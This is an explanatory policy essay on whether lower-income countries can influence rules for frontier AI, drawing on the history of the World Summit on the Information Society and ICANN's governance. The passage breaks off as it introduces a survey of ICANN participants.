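# Can lower-income countries shape the rules for frontier AI? Lessons from internet governance

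## What frontier AI rules are, and what counts as having a say in them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from two years ago may be ordinary today. A few companies build these models, mostly in the United States and China, but the effects reach every country. Chatham House, a London policy institute, thought it unlikely that the next big advance in cyber capability would come from anywhere else (*In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, 2026). Governments have started to write rules for frontier AI, and governments whose countries build none of it have started to ask for a part in writing them. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, counted 128 delegations that raised AI at the United Nations in 2026, compared with five in 2022, according to a Reuters story in Dunya News (*Developing nations demand greater say in AI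 governance*, 2026).

Lower-income countries have been asking for a say in how the internet is run for more than twenty years. Governments first argued at length over who should run it at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. WSIS created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN discussion meeting. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit, coordinates internet names and addresses.

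### What a rule for frontier AI looks like

Testing a frontier model before release can mean a report that the developer writes about its own model, a voluntary month of tests by government agencies, or a compulsory examination by outsiders, and much of the bargaining is over which of these the rules should adopt. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, uses developer reports. It covers developers of the most advanced and resource-intensive models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Before releasing or modifying such a model, a developer must publish a report on its capabilities, its intended uses and the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, according to the Washington think tank Brookings. At the federal level, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed at the start of June 2026 asks developers to let US agencies test their models for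 30 days before release, but developers may decline. In September 2026, twenty-two leaders asked for mandatory testing, and for qualified evaluators with enough access to judge the risks, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published.

A rule can also limit who may use a dangerous capability, and sometimes a company makes that rule. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it described as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and, through a scheme named Project Glasswing, gave access to 12 partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and some 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems first. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In June the US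 government imposed its own limit, ordering Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply by disabling both models for all customers. Access to Fable 5 returned less than three weeks later, after the government had relaxed the controls, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

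Incident reporting rules require developers to tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. The recipient matters as much as the deadline. California's reports go to the state's own emergency office, and the law gives a ministry in Sierra Leone no right to a copy. Sierra Leone did sign the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* in November 2026. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, governments and companies saw value in sharing timely information about serious incidents with one another, but they set no deadline for doing so.

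A country that builds no frontier models still has a stake in the rules for them, because other countries' models and rules affect it. The June order came from one government and switched off two models for users everywhere. Attacks cross borders just as easily. In July 2024, ransomware hit a technology provider serving hundreds of small banks across rural India, and customers of nearly 300 institutions could not pay digitally or withdraw cash. That attack predates models like Mythos, but FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* (2026), written for people who work on banking for the poor, treats it as an example of what faster, automated attacks could do to such lenders, and finds it unclear whether Glasswing's protections will ever extend to them. Standards affect these countries more slowly. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*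 that standards carry the assumptions of whoever wrote them, and that countries that did not write them pay to adapt.

### Votes and open doors

In a multilateral process, governments negotiate and decide, usually with one vote or one veto each, while in a multistakeholder process, companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments. The UN's definition of internet governance, which dates from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), describes governments, the private sector and civil society developing shared rules "in their respective roles". This wording suited supporters of both approaches because each side could interpret the roles in its own way.

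A multilateral process offers poor countries formal equality. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asking for this when she told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (Jahangir and Hendrix 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). States can also pool their votes. A bloc of 134 developing countries, more than two thirds of the UN's membership, has negotiated on AI there. One of its negotiators, Tony Oweke, later wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

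A multistakeholder process is meant to be open to anyone. An engineer in Kampala or a consumer group in Dhaka can join a working group without their government's permission, and a good technical argument is supposed to count regardless of who makes it. People from a country may therefore take part even if its government takes no interest.

Neither an equal vote nor open entry guarantees influence. Equal votes give most states little say if the states that host the developers stay away or settle the matter among themselves, and open entry does little for anyone who cannot afford to follow the work. Some arrangements offer neither. Nine companies signed the Paris Declaration alongside nine governments, but most of the world's states did not sign, and no civil society group did.

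### Why "developing countries" is not one interest group

UN debates group the countries seeking a say in frontier AI rules together as "developing countries", a loose term that covers India and Brazil as well as the poorest states. "Lower-income countries" is a narrower term for the World Bank's low-income and lower-middle-income groups, but it still includes both India and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

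India has a large diplomatic service and companies that train their own models. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly in 2026 that each nation has a right to shape its own AI ecosystem, including by developing its own models. A government in that position has reason to fear that a rule on frontier AI will lock in the current leaders' advantage before its own firms catch up.

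A small state, by contrast, might have a digital ministry of six staff who also look after phone licences and the government website. It will not train a frontier model, so a rule that delays a release by a month would barely affect it. It needs warnings it can act on, an evaluator who will answer its questions, and models it can download and adapt. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI recommended downloadable models as one workable route in November 2026, and that countries can build expertise with narrower systems or with open models and rented computing power. The open-model route depends on developers continuing to publish their models, so a rule against open models would hurt the small state far more than a strict testing rule.

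These governments were far apart in their September speeches. Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender the country's technological future "to paranoia", and Argentina's president promised not to regulate in advance. Pakistan's foreign minister took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that slowing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". The presidents of Kenya and South Africa had already signed the Call for Control. DR Congo and South Africa brought up their critical minerals, which most poor states cannot do. The governments could most easily agree on money and access. DR Congo backed a fund for capacity-building, and Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable technology. The bloc of 134 countries has no shared position on how strictly to test models or whether to slow development at all, so it cannot pool its votes on those questions.

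### Presence, voice, influence, benefit

Having a say can mean four different things, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose sixty states are negotiating an agreement on AI incidents. The draft requires each developer to warn the governments of countries where it has an office. No developer has an office in Kessara, a poor country of four million people, though its banks run on software that a frontier model could attack. Kessara's digital ministry has six people and sends one of them to the negotiations.

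- **Presence** is her seat in the room, with a nameplate on the table.
- **Voice** comes on the third day, when she proposes that warnings should go to every country where people use the affected software, and other delegations take up the point.
- **Influence** means that the final text contains her change and would not have contained it otherwise.
- **Benefit** arrives two years later, when a warning reaches Kessara on a Friday and its banks repair their systems over the weekend.

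A country can skip steps. If a large neighbour had wanted the same clause and would have got it alone, Kessara would benefit without having had any influence. Kessara could also win the clause and gain nothing, if the warnings came as long technical bulletins in English to a mailbox that nobody had time to open. Presence and voice are easy to count, so hosts of meetings like to report them. Rahman's count of 128 delegations measures voice. *Lessons from Internet Governance to AI Governance* (Mantilla-Leon and Camacho Gutierrez, 2024), from the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, sets a higher standard for meaningful participation, which has to go beyond attending meetings and sending written comments on drafts.

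A country has influenced a decision if the decision would have been different without it. This is hard to test because nobody can rerun the negotiation without that country. For example, the Call for Control, which Kenya and South Africa signed, asks for stronger oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and for trusted evaluation to be available in all regions. Kenya or South Africa may have asked for those words, but Norway and Finland, which launched the appeal, may equally have included them beforehand to attract signatures. That would still be a kind of influence, since the drafters would have been anticipating what African governments wanted, but it would not appear in any record.

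Influence is also hard to judge because delegations claim credit at home for changes that were coming anyway, and powerful states readily concede points that don't hurt their interests. When countries negotiate as a bloc, removing one member would rarely change the outcome even where removing the whole bloc would, so it makes sense to test the whole bloc's influence. The most convincing evidence, which few negotiations provide in full, is a dated proposal, an earlier draft that lacked it, a final text that includes it, and a powerful party that had opposed it.

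### Participation cost and capture

Participation cost is the money, staff time, expertise and language skill that a participant needs to take part effectively. Drawing on reports by UN human rights experts, Mantilla-Leon and Camacho Gutierrez list visa restrictions, travel and accommodation, poor access to information, and short deadlines for submitting a position as barriers to non-governmental groups. Language is another barrier. A 2017 review of ICANN's user community criticised the organisation's reliance on English as potentially alienating to many participants. Participation cost also rises with the number of forums. The research group Global Partners Digital counted 50 active international AI governance initiatives in October 2023. If one official can follow five of them properly, covering them all takes ten officials, but Kessara's ministry has six.

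Capture is control of a formally open process by actors with more money, staff or legal resources than the rest. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule, because a company that can put a lawyer on every weekly call ends up drafting the text, while people who can come only once a year are left to comment on it.

Critics of multistakeholder processes think high costs and capture are built into the design. They argue that joining is free but staying involved is expensive, so well-funded participants outlast the rest, and a poor state has given up its vote, the one asset that costs it nothing. Defenders think money and better rules can reduce these problems, and they ask what the alternative would be. Komaitis (2023), in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, argues that there are too many questions for states or businesses to answer alone, and credits civil society with keeping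 both in check. Komaitis, a former Internet Society director, also admits that the internet left a digital divide and wants the Global South included in AI governance from the beginning.

Mantilla-Leon and Camacho Gutierrez warn that industry capture threatens multi-sector processes in practice, but they want to strengthen those processes by reducing financial and language barriers and making the companies' role more open. They also quote a UN expert who found the G20 and BRICS+, which are clubs of governments, "practically inaccessible to the public". Companies can influence governments-only processes too. Chatham House noted reports that technology companies had lobbied against an earlier version of Trump's executive order that allowed a longer testing period.

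*The crucial and contested global public good*, a study of ICANN, prefers the multistakeholder model to an intergovernmental one because it finds the multistakeholder model more transparent and accountable. It also concedes that ICANN is not adequately democratic, and doubts that any international system with so diverse a membership could be. A critic could accept these findings and still object that the study's criteria leave out equality between states. The dispute is partly about evidence, namely whether travel grants, translation and paid staff can narrow the gap in participation enough to matter, and partly about who is owed a say. Defenders of the multistakeholder model can point out that a repressive government's vote gives its citizens no voice, and critics can reply that nobody elected the engineers or the companies either.

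## The World Summit on the Information Society: a negotiation every government could join

In 2001 the G8 governments asked for proposals to bring poorer countries more fully into international decisions about information and communications technology (ICT). Britain's Department for International Development commissioned a study of what kept them out. The study, *Louder Voices* (MacLean, Souter and colleagues, 2002), examined three institutions and six countries. Governments vote in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, and negotiate binding commitments in the World Trade Organization (WTO), but in ICANN they only advise. Brazil, India and South Africa already had some influence in such bodies, while Nepal, Tanzania and Zambia had little.

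The researchers interviewed people who had taken part in an ICANN meeting in Accra, an ITU conference in Istanbul and the WTO's telecommunications talks, and local experts studied policy-making in each country. Interviewees often named lack of awareness as the biggest barrier. Officials did not see what the technology could do for development, or how international decisions affected their regulations. Interviewees commented most on weak policy-making at home. Ministries did not talk to one another, many countries had no national strategy, and delegates went to meetings without consulting anyone beforehand or reporting back afterwards. In Tanzania, interviewees were unsure how their country was represented at the WTO on communications services, and some guessed that the trade ministry handled it.

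Few interviewees complained about a shortage of travel money. They complained more about how it was spent, because some fellowships led to "the wrong people attending meetings for the wrong reasons". An international organisation pays the fare, but a government usually picks the traveller, and the organisation's staff often cannot insist on qualifications. MacLean and colleagues concluded that more travel money would do little good unless it was awarded on the basis of qualifications and performance. They also thought even poor countries would find the money once their leaders made ICT a priority.

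The evidence on money in *Louder Voices* is mixed, though. The researchers also sent a questionnaire to ministries, regulators, NGOs and academics in other developing countries, and the written replies gave money a prominent place. Many of the interviewees had attended the meetings, so the fare had not stopped them. India had complained that most ITU study groups met in Geneva, which priced out experts from Latin America and southern Africa. Much of what the researchers called capacity also costs money, because a ministry needs to pay decent salaries to keep engineers whom phone companies would like to hire. A travel grant gets people to meetings, but *Louder Voices* gives good reason to doubt that it achieves much more by itself.

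### How the summit worked

WSIS was easier for these governments to negotiate in, because a UN summit gives every state an equal place and deals with general principles, which take less technical knowledge than radio spectrum or trade schedules. The idea came from a 1998 ITU conference, which adopted it on the last day without debate. Switzerland and Tunisia both offered to host, and the UN failed to choose between them, so there were two summits, in December 2003 and November 2005.

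Government delegates wrote the summit's texts in preparatory committees, starting from proposals from regional conferences. They worked by consensus, so a determined government could hold up any wording it disliked. Heads of state came at the end to make speeches and approve the texts. Companies and civil society groups could lobby and had limited speaking time, but only governments negotiated.

Following the negotiations was expensive. According to the calendar in Souter's *Whose Information Society?* (2006), an official who went to every global negotiating session and both summits would have made ten trips and spent 73 days in session, including weekends but not counting regional conferences. Some smaller countries had no diplomatic mission in Geneva to cover the meetings. In the first phase, between ten and fifteen of Africa's 54 countries missed each preparatory committee, but only six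 missed the Geneva summit.

These attendance figures come from *Whose Summit?* (Souter, 2007), the fullest study of the summit. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, commissioned it. Souter and a colleague, Abiodun Jagun, observed the whole four-year process and read its documents. They collected questionnaires and interviews from many participants, interviewed forty key actors in detail, and drew on case studies of Bangladesh, Ecuador, Ethiopia, India and Kenya. Neither APC nor Souter was a neutral outsider. APC's director sat on one of the summit's two expert groups and another of its staff sat on the other. Souter had also helped to write *Louder Voices*, so the two studies are not fully independent where they agree. But Souter was critical of APC's own side too, judging that civil society had won few policy gains for its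 money.

Governments registered far more delegates for the summit's ceremonies than for the meeting that settled its argument about money. The delegate lists include 3,676 official delegates for Geneva and 4,450 for Tunis, but 901 for the preparatory committee of February 2005, where that argument was settled.

| Country | Geneva summit, December 2003 | Preparatory committee, February 2005 | Tunis summit, November 2005 |
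|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66 | 20 | 130 |
| Brazil | 47 | 25 | 37 |
| India | 16 | 6 | 63 |
| South Africa | 79 | 16 | 95 |
| Senegal | 39 | 19 | 60 |
| Kenya | 35 | 8 | 44 |
| Mozambique | 34 | 2 | 40 |
| Togo | 7 | 1 | 43 |
| Sierra Leone | 4 | none | 3 |

Mozambique's two delegates could not have followed the committee as closely as Brazil's twenty-five, although Souter warned that a large delegation is not necessarily an influential one. It also mattered who the delegates were. The ITU ran the summit and sent invitations to the ministries it knew, so apart from diplomats, most delegates came from telecommunications ministries, regulators and the old state phone companies. Few worked in health, education or finance ministries, or ran their country's internet. Women made up 19 per cent of official delegates at each summit.

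### The Digital Solidarity Fund

President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal proposed a new fund, probably under the UN, to pay for networks and services in poor countries. Many African governments and civil society groups backed it, as did India. Donor governments opposed it. They had already agreed their aid priorities in the Millennium Development Goals and the 2002 Monterrey Consensus on financing development, and they feared that a separate fund would take money from water, power, health and schools. They also believed that private investors were meeting the need. The evidence partly supported this belief. For years the least developed countries had about one telephone for every two hundred people, until private investment and mobile phones quickly raised the figure. It was much less clear whether investors would also build broadband or networks in remote areas.

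The argument nearly left the Geneva summit without a text to sign. At the last minute, the Swiss president of the preparatory committee persuaded both sides to refer it to a Task Force on Financial Mechanisms under the UN Secretary-General. Donors made sure its terms of reference began with a review of existing funding. The task force met twice and relied on consultants. Senegal's communications minister was a member, with the fund's deputy manager as his alternate, but the fund's advocates took almost no part in the task force's work, apparently by choice. The task force recommended making countries more attractive to private investors and coordinating existing aid better, and said very little about the proposed fund.

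In February 2005, at the African regional conference in Accra, the World Bank and the European Commission offered a new programme of support for infrastructure in Africa. Two weeks later the preparatory committee accepted the task force's conclusions, ending the dispute. The fund opened in Geneva on 14 March 2005, outside the WSIS process, on the initiative of the city and of Senegal's president. In the Tunis Agenda, the main text of the second summit, governments welcomed it as a voluntary mechanism open to anyone who wanted to contribute. By early 2007 the fund had done little, and many of Souter's interviewees regarded it as a way of saving face.

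The proposal failed, but it may have won African governments something else. Some interviewees from the development agencies told Souter that donors made the Accra offer to avoid the fund, and the timing fits. But the agencies had also begun to doubt that private money would be enough, so they might have offered something similar anyway. If the proposal did prompt the offer, it was because the summit ran on consensus and heads of state were already on their way to Geneva, so African governments could delay a document that rich countries would have been embarrassed not to sign. They do not normally have that kind of leverage over the World Bank.

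Support for the fund was also weaker than it looked. It was strongest among French-speaking West African states, and some delegates from elsewhere in Africa had private doubts. Telecommunications officials wanted more money for their sector, but donors suspected that finance ministries in the same governments did not. Some national development leaders privately admitted that they agreed with the donors and had supported the fund out of solidarity.

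### Who should control the internet

Hardly anyone raised internet governance in the first phase until the last regional conference, in Beirut in February 2003. African governments had held their conference in May 2002, before the first preparatory committee, so they had no regional discussion of the issue that came to dominate the summit. The complaint was that the United States had ultimate control over ICANN and over the root servers, the computers at the top of the system that matches internet names to addresses. Washington had barely used this power, but could in principle use it to affect any country's place on the internet.

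China, Brazil, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran led the criticism. The United States, most other rich countries and business groups answered that the internet had grown quickly because governments had left it alone, and that ITU-style oversight would slow it down. Civil society groups wanted developing countries to have more say but feared that more power for governments would mean more censorship. Souter's interviewees also gave less principled reasons for the dispute. Some ITU officials and member states wanted the ITU to take over the internet. The issue arose just before the invasion of Iraq, and many of the governments most hostile to the American position were also the most hostile to the war. Governments could also argue at little risk, because the internet would keep working whatever anyone said in Geneva.

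The Geneva summit also referred this dispute to an expert group, the Working Group on Internet Governance. Its forty members came from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community, and Nitin Desai, an Indian former UN official, chaired it. Desai told members to speak for themselves, saying "I" instead of "we". They did their own drafting and held sessions that anyone could join. The group included officials from Iran, Pakistan, Brazil and Britain, but none from the US government.

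Its report in June 2005 supplied the definition of internet governance that the UN still uses, and held that no single government should have a pre-eminent role. Members could not agree on who should replace the United States, so they set out four options:

- a council of governments, tied to the UN, that would take over ICANN's functions;
- no new oversight body, but perhaps a stronger committee of governments inside ICANN;
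- an international council, independent of the UN, that would do ICANN's work;
- a council of governments for policy, a successor to ICANN led by the private sector, and a discussion forum open to everyone.

They also proposed a forum for discussing internet policy, whichever option governments preferred. The United States refused to treat the report as a basis for negotiation, but delegates discussed it at length. The European Union broke with the United States and proposed "enhanced cooperation" among governments. Negotiators reached agreement on the evening before the Tunis summit opened, and many participants credited the chair of the talks, the Pakistani ambassador Masood Khan.

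The Tunis Agenda kept enhanced cooperation, which was meant to let governments deal with international internet policy "on an equal footing". Governments did not agree on a mechanism and left it for later. Supporters of a larger role for governments could read the words as a promise, while the United States could read them as describing existing practice. Governments also recognised in the agenda that existing arrangements had worked effectively, and promised not to interfere in decisions about one another's country domains, such as Kenya's .ke.

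They also created the IGF, a forum where anyone could discuss internet policy but which had no power to make decisions. Much of its mandate began as wording from civil society groups. This is the best-documented case of influence at WSIS, because the proposal appears in the working group's report five months before governments adopted it. It was also the easiest kind of proposal to concede, since the IGF took no power from anyone. The United States "made no significant concessions" on the demand that had started the dispute, according to Global Information Society Watch's *WSIS* (2007).

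Least developed countries got even less from the argument than Brazil or China did. Several of their delegates, particularly from Africa, complained that the larger states, which one delegate called "the ultras", had turned the talks into a political contest and crowded out practical matters such as the cost of international connections. Late in the negotiations, Bangladesh introduced a passage encouraging companies to negotiate lower interconnection rates (the charges for passing traffic between networks) for the poorest countries. This was a clear case of a poor country changing the text, but the benefit depended on whether companies chose to cut their prices.

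### What the junior delegations meant

Industrial countries mostly sent less senior people to WSIS than developing countries did. Their delegations were still large, as the American one was in Tunis, and France and Italy sent 146 people each. But these countries did not regard the summit as a place where important decisions were made. Several representatives of major countries told Souter that their main aim was to stop decisions they disliked.

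They had good reason to see it that way. WSIS texts were not binding, unlike the WTO's agreements and the decisions of the ITU's spectrum conferences, and both bodies carried on during the summit years with very little reference to WSIS. ICANN and the US government ran the names system, and donors decided on aid under their own agreements. The same governments took part more heavily in the disputes over the fund and internet governance, the two in which they could have lost money or control. This contrast is better evidence of the summit's limited importance than the rank of their delegates, since a junior diplomat can block a consensus as well as a minister can.

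Their lack of interest elsewhere left room for others. Developing countries led much of the preparatory work and spoke up more than they did in the ITU or the WTO. But few interviewees thought these countries had gained much of what they wanted, and many of the weaknesses that *Louder Voices* had described remained. African governments submitted a list of 21 priorities, which made it hard to tell which ones they would fight for.

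None of the five countries in the case studies used the summit to press a strong national agenda. India's telecommunications department wanted to show off the country's technology industry, and the development ministries ignored its invitation to join in. Ethiopia's government missed the African conference in 2002 and afterwards mostly reacted to drafts. Ecuador consulted widely in the first phase but could not settle on a national position. Kenyans who had gone to the African conference realised how badly prepared they were, and civil society groups organised in response. Kenya's government took a large mixed delegation to Geneva, and business and civil society groups later formed a lasting alliance, the Kenya ICT Action Network, to lobby on technology policy. The network contributed significantly to Kenya's position for Tunis. Kenya's input remained more reactive than proactive, but Kenya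 was the only one of the five whose case study suggested that the summit might change how government worked with outsiders.

Many officials from developing countries also said that their governments took ICT more seriously after WSIS. The summit was supposed to attract money to the field, but donors' interest may have peaked around that time. Fewer development agencies attended the ITU's development conference in 2006 than in 2002, and Britain's development department lowered the status of its ICT work.

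Fifteen years after *Louder Voices*, Souter revisited its findings. Developing countries had become more vocal in UN debates, especially through the G77, a bloc of 134 countries. They still had very little say in the internet's technical direction, and Northern governments led the forums on cybersecurity. The number of forums had grown so much that even rich countries found the schedule demanding.

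### The twenty-year review

The General Assembly reviewed the results of WSIS in 2015 and again at a meeting in New York on 16 and 17 December 2025. The bargaining ran late, and the fourth revision of the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) is dated 13 December, three days before the meeting began. States adopted the final text by consensus on 17 December, as resolution 80/173. According to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, Iran complained at the closing session about the development part of the text and how the negotiation had gone, but it did not break the consensus.

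Governments again disagreed over money for digital development and settled on another task force. The adopted text acknowledges that financing is a problem and invites the ITU to set up an internal group to study it, which Global Partners Digital (2025) describes as a compromise. The group will assess gaps in how digital development is funded and recommend improvements. It can recommend a fund but has no money to put into one. It is due to report to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development in 2027, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. At the Geneva summit, African governments brought the negotiations close to failure before they accepted a task force, and its members included ministers from Senegal, Egypt and Azerbaijan. The new group consists of UN agencies, so governments will have to wait for its report before they can challenge its conclusions.

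The G77 also wanted stronger AI commitments to build skills and transfer technology. The European Union and others wanted the WSIS texts to stay neutral between technologies and to leave AI to the approach in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had agreed in 2024. The outcome mostly followed the European position, as Global Partners Digital reported, though it included a proposed fellowship for building AI skills.

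On control of the internet, governments agreed twenty years after Tunis to make the IGF permanent and asked for a government track within it, a stronger secretariat and more work between the annual meetings. A government track could help poorer countries, since people at the IGF had complained every year that too few officials from those countries took part. But the IGF still has no power to decide anything, so governments that wanted authority over the internet gained only a permanent place to discuss it. Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, also pointed out that the forum's methods and funding still needed work.

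The review also had a channel for people outside government, the Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board, which was meant to widen participation. Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026), in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, recommend it to the organisers of the UN's new AI talks as an example of how to reach marginalised communities. The board could advise, but only states could adopt the resolution. Pielemeier and colleagues name no passage in the text that came from the board, so their case for it rests on who was consulted. Desai's working group went further in 2005 by writing its own report, which governments then had to answer and which led to the IGF.

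## ICANN: who carries weight in the body that runs internet names

The Tunis summit left ICANN almost unchanged. Governments that had wanted to take over its functions settled for a discussion forum, and ICANN kept running the internet's names under a contract with the US Commerce Department that lasted until 2016. People outside government make most of ICANN's decisions, which bind companies, so it is a good test of whether open participation gives people from poorer countries any influence.

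ICANN's power comes from maintaining a few lists. Through a small technical unit, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), it keeps the master list of top-level domains, the endings such as .com and .ke, and records who runs each one. An ending missing from the list does not work for ordinary users. IANA also allocates large blocks of internet addresses to five regional registries, including one for Africa, and keeps tables of technical codes for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's standards. Companies that run generic endings such as .com, or sell names under them, sign contracts requiring them to follow ICANN's policies, but Kenya decides for itself how to run .ke. ICANN has no power over what websites publish or what internet access costs.

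### How a policy gets made

A rule for generic endings starts in the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), one of three bodies inside ICANN that make policy. The other two deal with country endings and with addresses. The GNSO's council sets up a working group, which outsiders can often join for free. Members usually meet on a weekly call in English. They publish a draft, invite public comments, revise it and look for consensus. This process can take years. The group that rewrote the rules for new endings worked from 2016 to 2021. Then the council votes. If it approves the policy by a large enough majority, ICANN's board can reject it only with more than two thirds of the vote.

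The people who attend the calls therefore shape a policy more than the directors who approve it. Domain companies have good reason to attend, since their income depends on the result. They also have a strong position in the council, which votes in two houses. The companies that run domain endings and those that sell names to the public have one house almost to themselves. Trademark lawyers, business users, internet providers and civil society groups share the other. Governments have no vote in either house but can give advice through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). The At-Large Advisory Committee gives advice on behalf of individual internet users.

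The board has sixteen voting directors. The three policy bodies choose six of them, a nominating committee chooses eight, the At-Large users choose one, and ICANN's chief executive holds the last seat. Each of ICANN's five world regions must have at least one director. Governments choose no directors, but the GAC's chair attends without a vote.

### What governments' advice can do

The GAC has more than 180 members, and Tuvalu's representative has the same standing there as Germany's. The force of the committee's advice depends on whether any government formally objected to it. If none did, the board can reject the advice only by a vote of at least 60 per cent of its members, and must then look for a solution both sides can accept, as Digital Watch's *GAC sessions on the implementation of new bylaws* explains. A rejection therefore needs ten of the sixteen directors. If the talks fail, the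 board can still go against the advice. If a government did object, the board only has to consider the advice and explain any decision not to follow it.

The GAC can delay the board's decisions but cannot block them. In 2011 the board went against governments when it approved .xxx, a domain ending for pornography. BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* lists the consequences of a refusal: delay, repeated explanation, diplomatic friction, and the risk that governments will pursue the same policy through national law. Directors may give way before any vote to avoid these consequences, and that influence would not appear in the voting record. Giving way also carries risks, as the later dispute over .amazon showed.

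The 60 per cent rule dates from 2016. Civil society had fought an earlier proposal to make governments' advice harder to reject. ICANN's Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group (NCSG) called that proposal "a terrible idea" that would move power from the community to a less accountable and less transparent body. Civil society groups had also been wary of governments at WSIS.

A less noticed change in 2016 probably mattered more to poorer countries. The ICANN group rewriting the rules considered what would happen if the GAC switched from consensus to majority voting (Stress Test 18 in ICANN's *Annex 11*). Under the old bylaws, the board would have had to negotiate over whatever most governments wanted. The group therefore limited that duty to advice that no government had opposed, though the GAC may still switch to majority voting.

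If the G77 had agreed on a common position on domain policy, its members could have outvoted everyone else in the GAC. The amendment removed most of that advantage, because a single objection, from the United States or any other government, is enough to weaken the GAC's advice. Consensus also protects small states, since a majority led by Brazil, India or China can't speak for them against their will.

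### The end of American oversight

In March 2014 the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, announced that it would give up its oversight of IANA. This would meet, at least on paper, the main complaint governments had raised at WSIS. The United States had lost much of the trust it had enjoyed as the internet's caretaker because of Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, and Brazil was about to host NETmundial, a conference on how to run the internet differently.

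According to *The crucial and contested global public good*, the NTIA asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a plan, but said in advance that it would reject any plan that replaced the NTIA with a government-led or intergovernmental organisation. This condition ruled out most of the options that the UN's Working Group on Internet Governance had offered in 2005.

ICANN designed the transition process. Palladino and Santaniello found in *Legitimacy, Power, and Inequalities in the Multistakeholder Internet Governance* (2020) that ICANN called for members of the main group without first putting the group's structure to a vote, inside or outside ICANN. Hill sets out their findings at length in *Multistakeholder Internet Governance Still Doesn't Live Up to Its PR*. He is a former senior official of the ITU, which lost the contest over internet names to ICANN, and he now campaigns on internet governance,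 so he was sympathetic to the book's criticism.

A coordination group of thirty people then asked the three "operational communities" to each write one part of the plan. The IETF took the technical codes, the regional registries took the addresses, and an ICANN group took the names. Another ICANN group wrote new rules for holding the board to account. People from outside these organisations could speak but had no vote, and had played no part in writing the procedures. The drafting was complicated, which favoured participants with funding and spare time. The address registries shared out places more evenly than the others. Each of their five regions had three people, so Africa had as many as North America.

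ICANN's member organisations had to approve the plan before it went to the US government. The GAC could not agree to endorse the whole plan, but it did not object to sending it on. The board forwarded it in March 2016 to the NTIA, which found in June that it met the conditions, and the contract ended on 1 October. According to Palladino and Santaniello, some of the main drafters had worried throughout about what the US government would accept.

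The plan gave the NTIA's oversight role to ICANN's own community. Five groups, including the GAC, now form an "Empowered Community", which can remove directors and reject budgets. For example, ICANN (2026) announced that the budget its board adopted in May 2026 would take effect on 1 July unless the Empowered Community raised a petition against it. Rejecting a budget requires the support of four of the five groups, with no more than one objecting. Governments therefore have one vote in five, and they need consensus among themselves to cast it.

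Palladino and Santaniello counted 90 seats in the groups that drafted and decided on the plan. US citizens held 20, far from a majority, and 56 of the people involved represented technical or operational interests. Holding a seat does not prove that someone got what they wanted. But the two researchers also found that most members of the group working on names already belonged to ICANN's organisations or attended its meetings, and that many had ties to several sectors at once, so someone counted as civil society might also have worked for a domain company. They concluded that the process had over-represented Western, technical and business interests, marginalised developing countries and civil society, and strengthened the positions of those who were already dominant. ICANN also stayed in California under US law, which leaves the US government some ultimate control.

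Defenders can reply that the process included the people who operate the system, and that names and addresses have kept working since. Even Hill concedes that ICANN and IANA do their jobs. *The crucial and contested global public good* adds that the transition strengthened ICANN's internal accountability, and that UN members acknowledged again in 2015 that the existing arrangements worked.

Both sides could accept most of each other's facts, because they disagree about who has a stake in IANA. Palladino and Santaniello admit this, writing that the process was inclusive and fair enough for anyone who thinks IANA concerns mainly ICANN, the IETF and the address registries, and a failure for anyone who thinks its stakeholders go well beyond them. The defenders' reply is good evidence that the plan was technically sound, but it does not address the complaint of a ministry in Malawi that never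 expected the system to break and wanted to know why it had no part in running it.

The governments that had complained at WSIS got part of what they wanted. Washington no longer authorises changes to the master list, in line with the 2005 working group's report, but governments did not get the "equal footing" with one another that the Tunis Agenda had promised. It is hard to know how much the critics contributed to the change. Criticism from abroad and anger over surveillance help to explain why it happened in 2014, but US governments had planned to privatise the system since the 1990s. The NTIA's conditions excluded what the critics wanted beyond that plan.

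### What ICANN's regulars think of it

Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, asked ICANN's regular participants who has influence there. They defined regulars as people who had attended at least three of the nine main meetings between October 2015 and June 2018. Their 467 interviews, a response rate of 49.0 per cent, covered all 30 people who had served on the board in that period, 132 members of staff and 305 people from the wider community.

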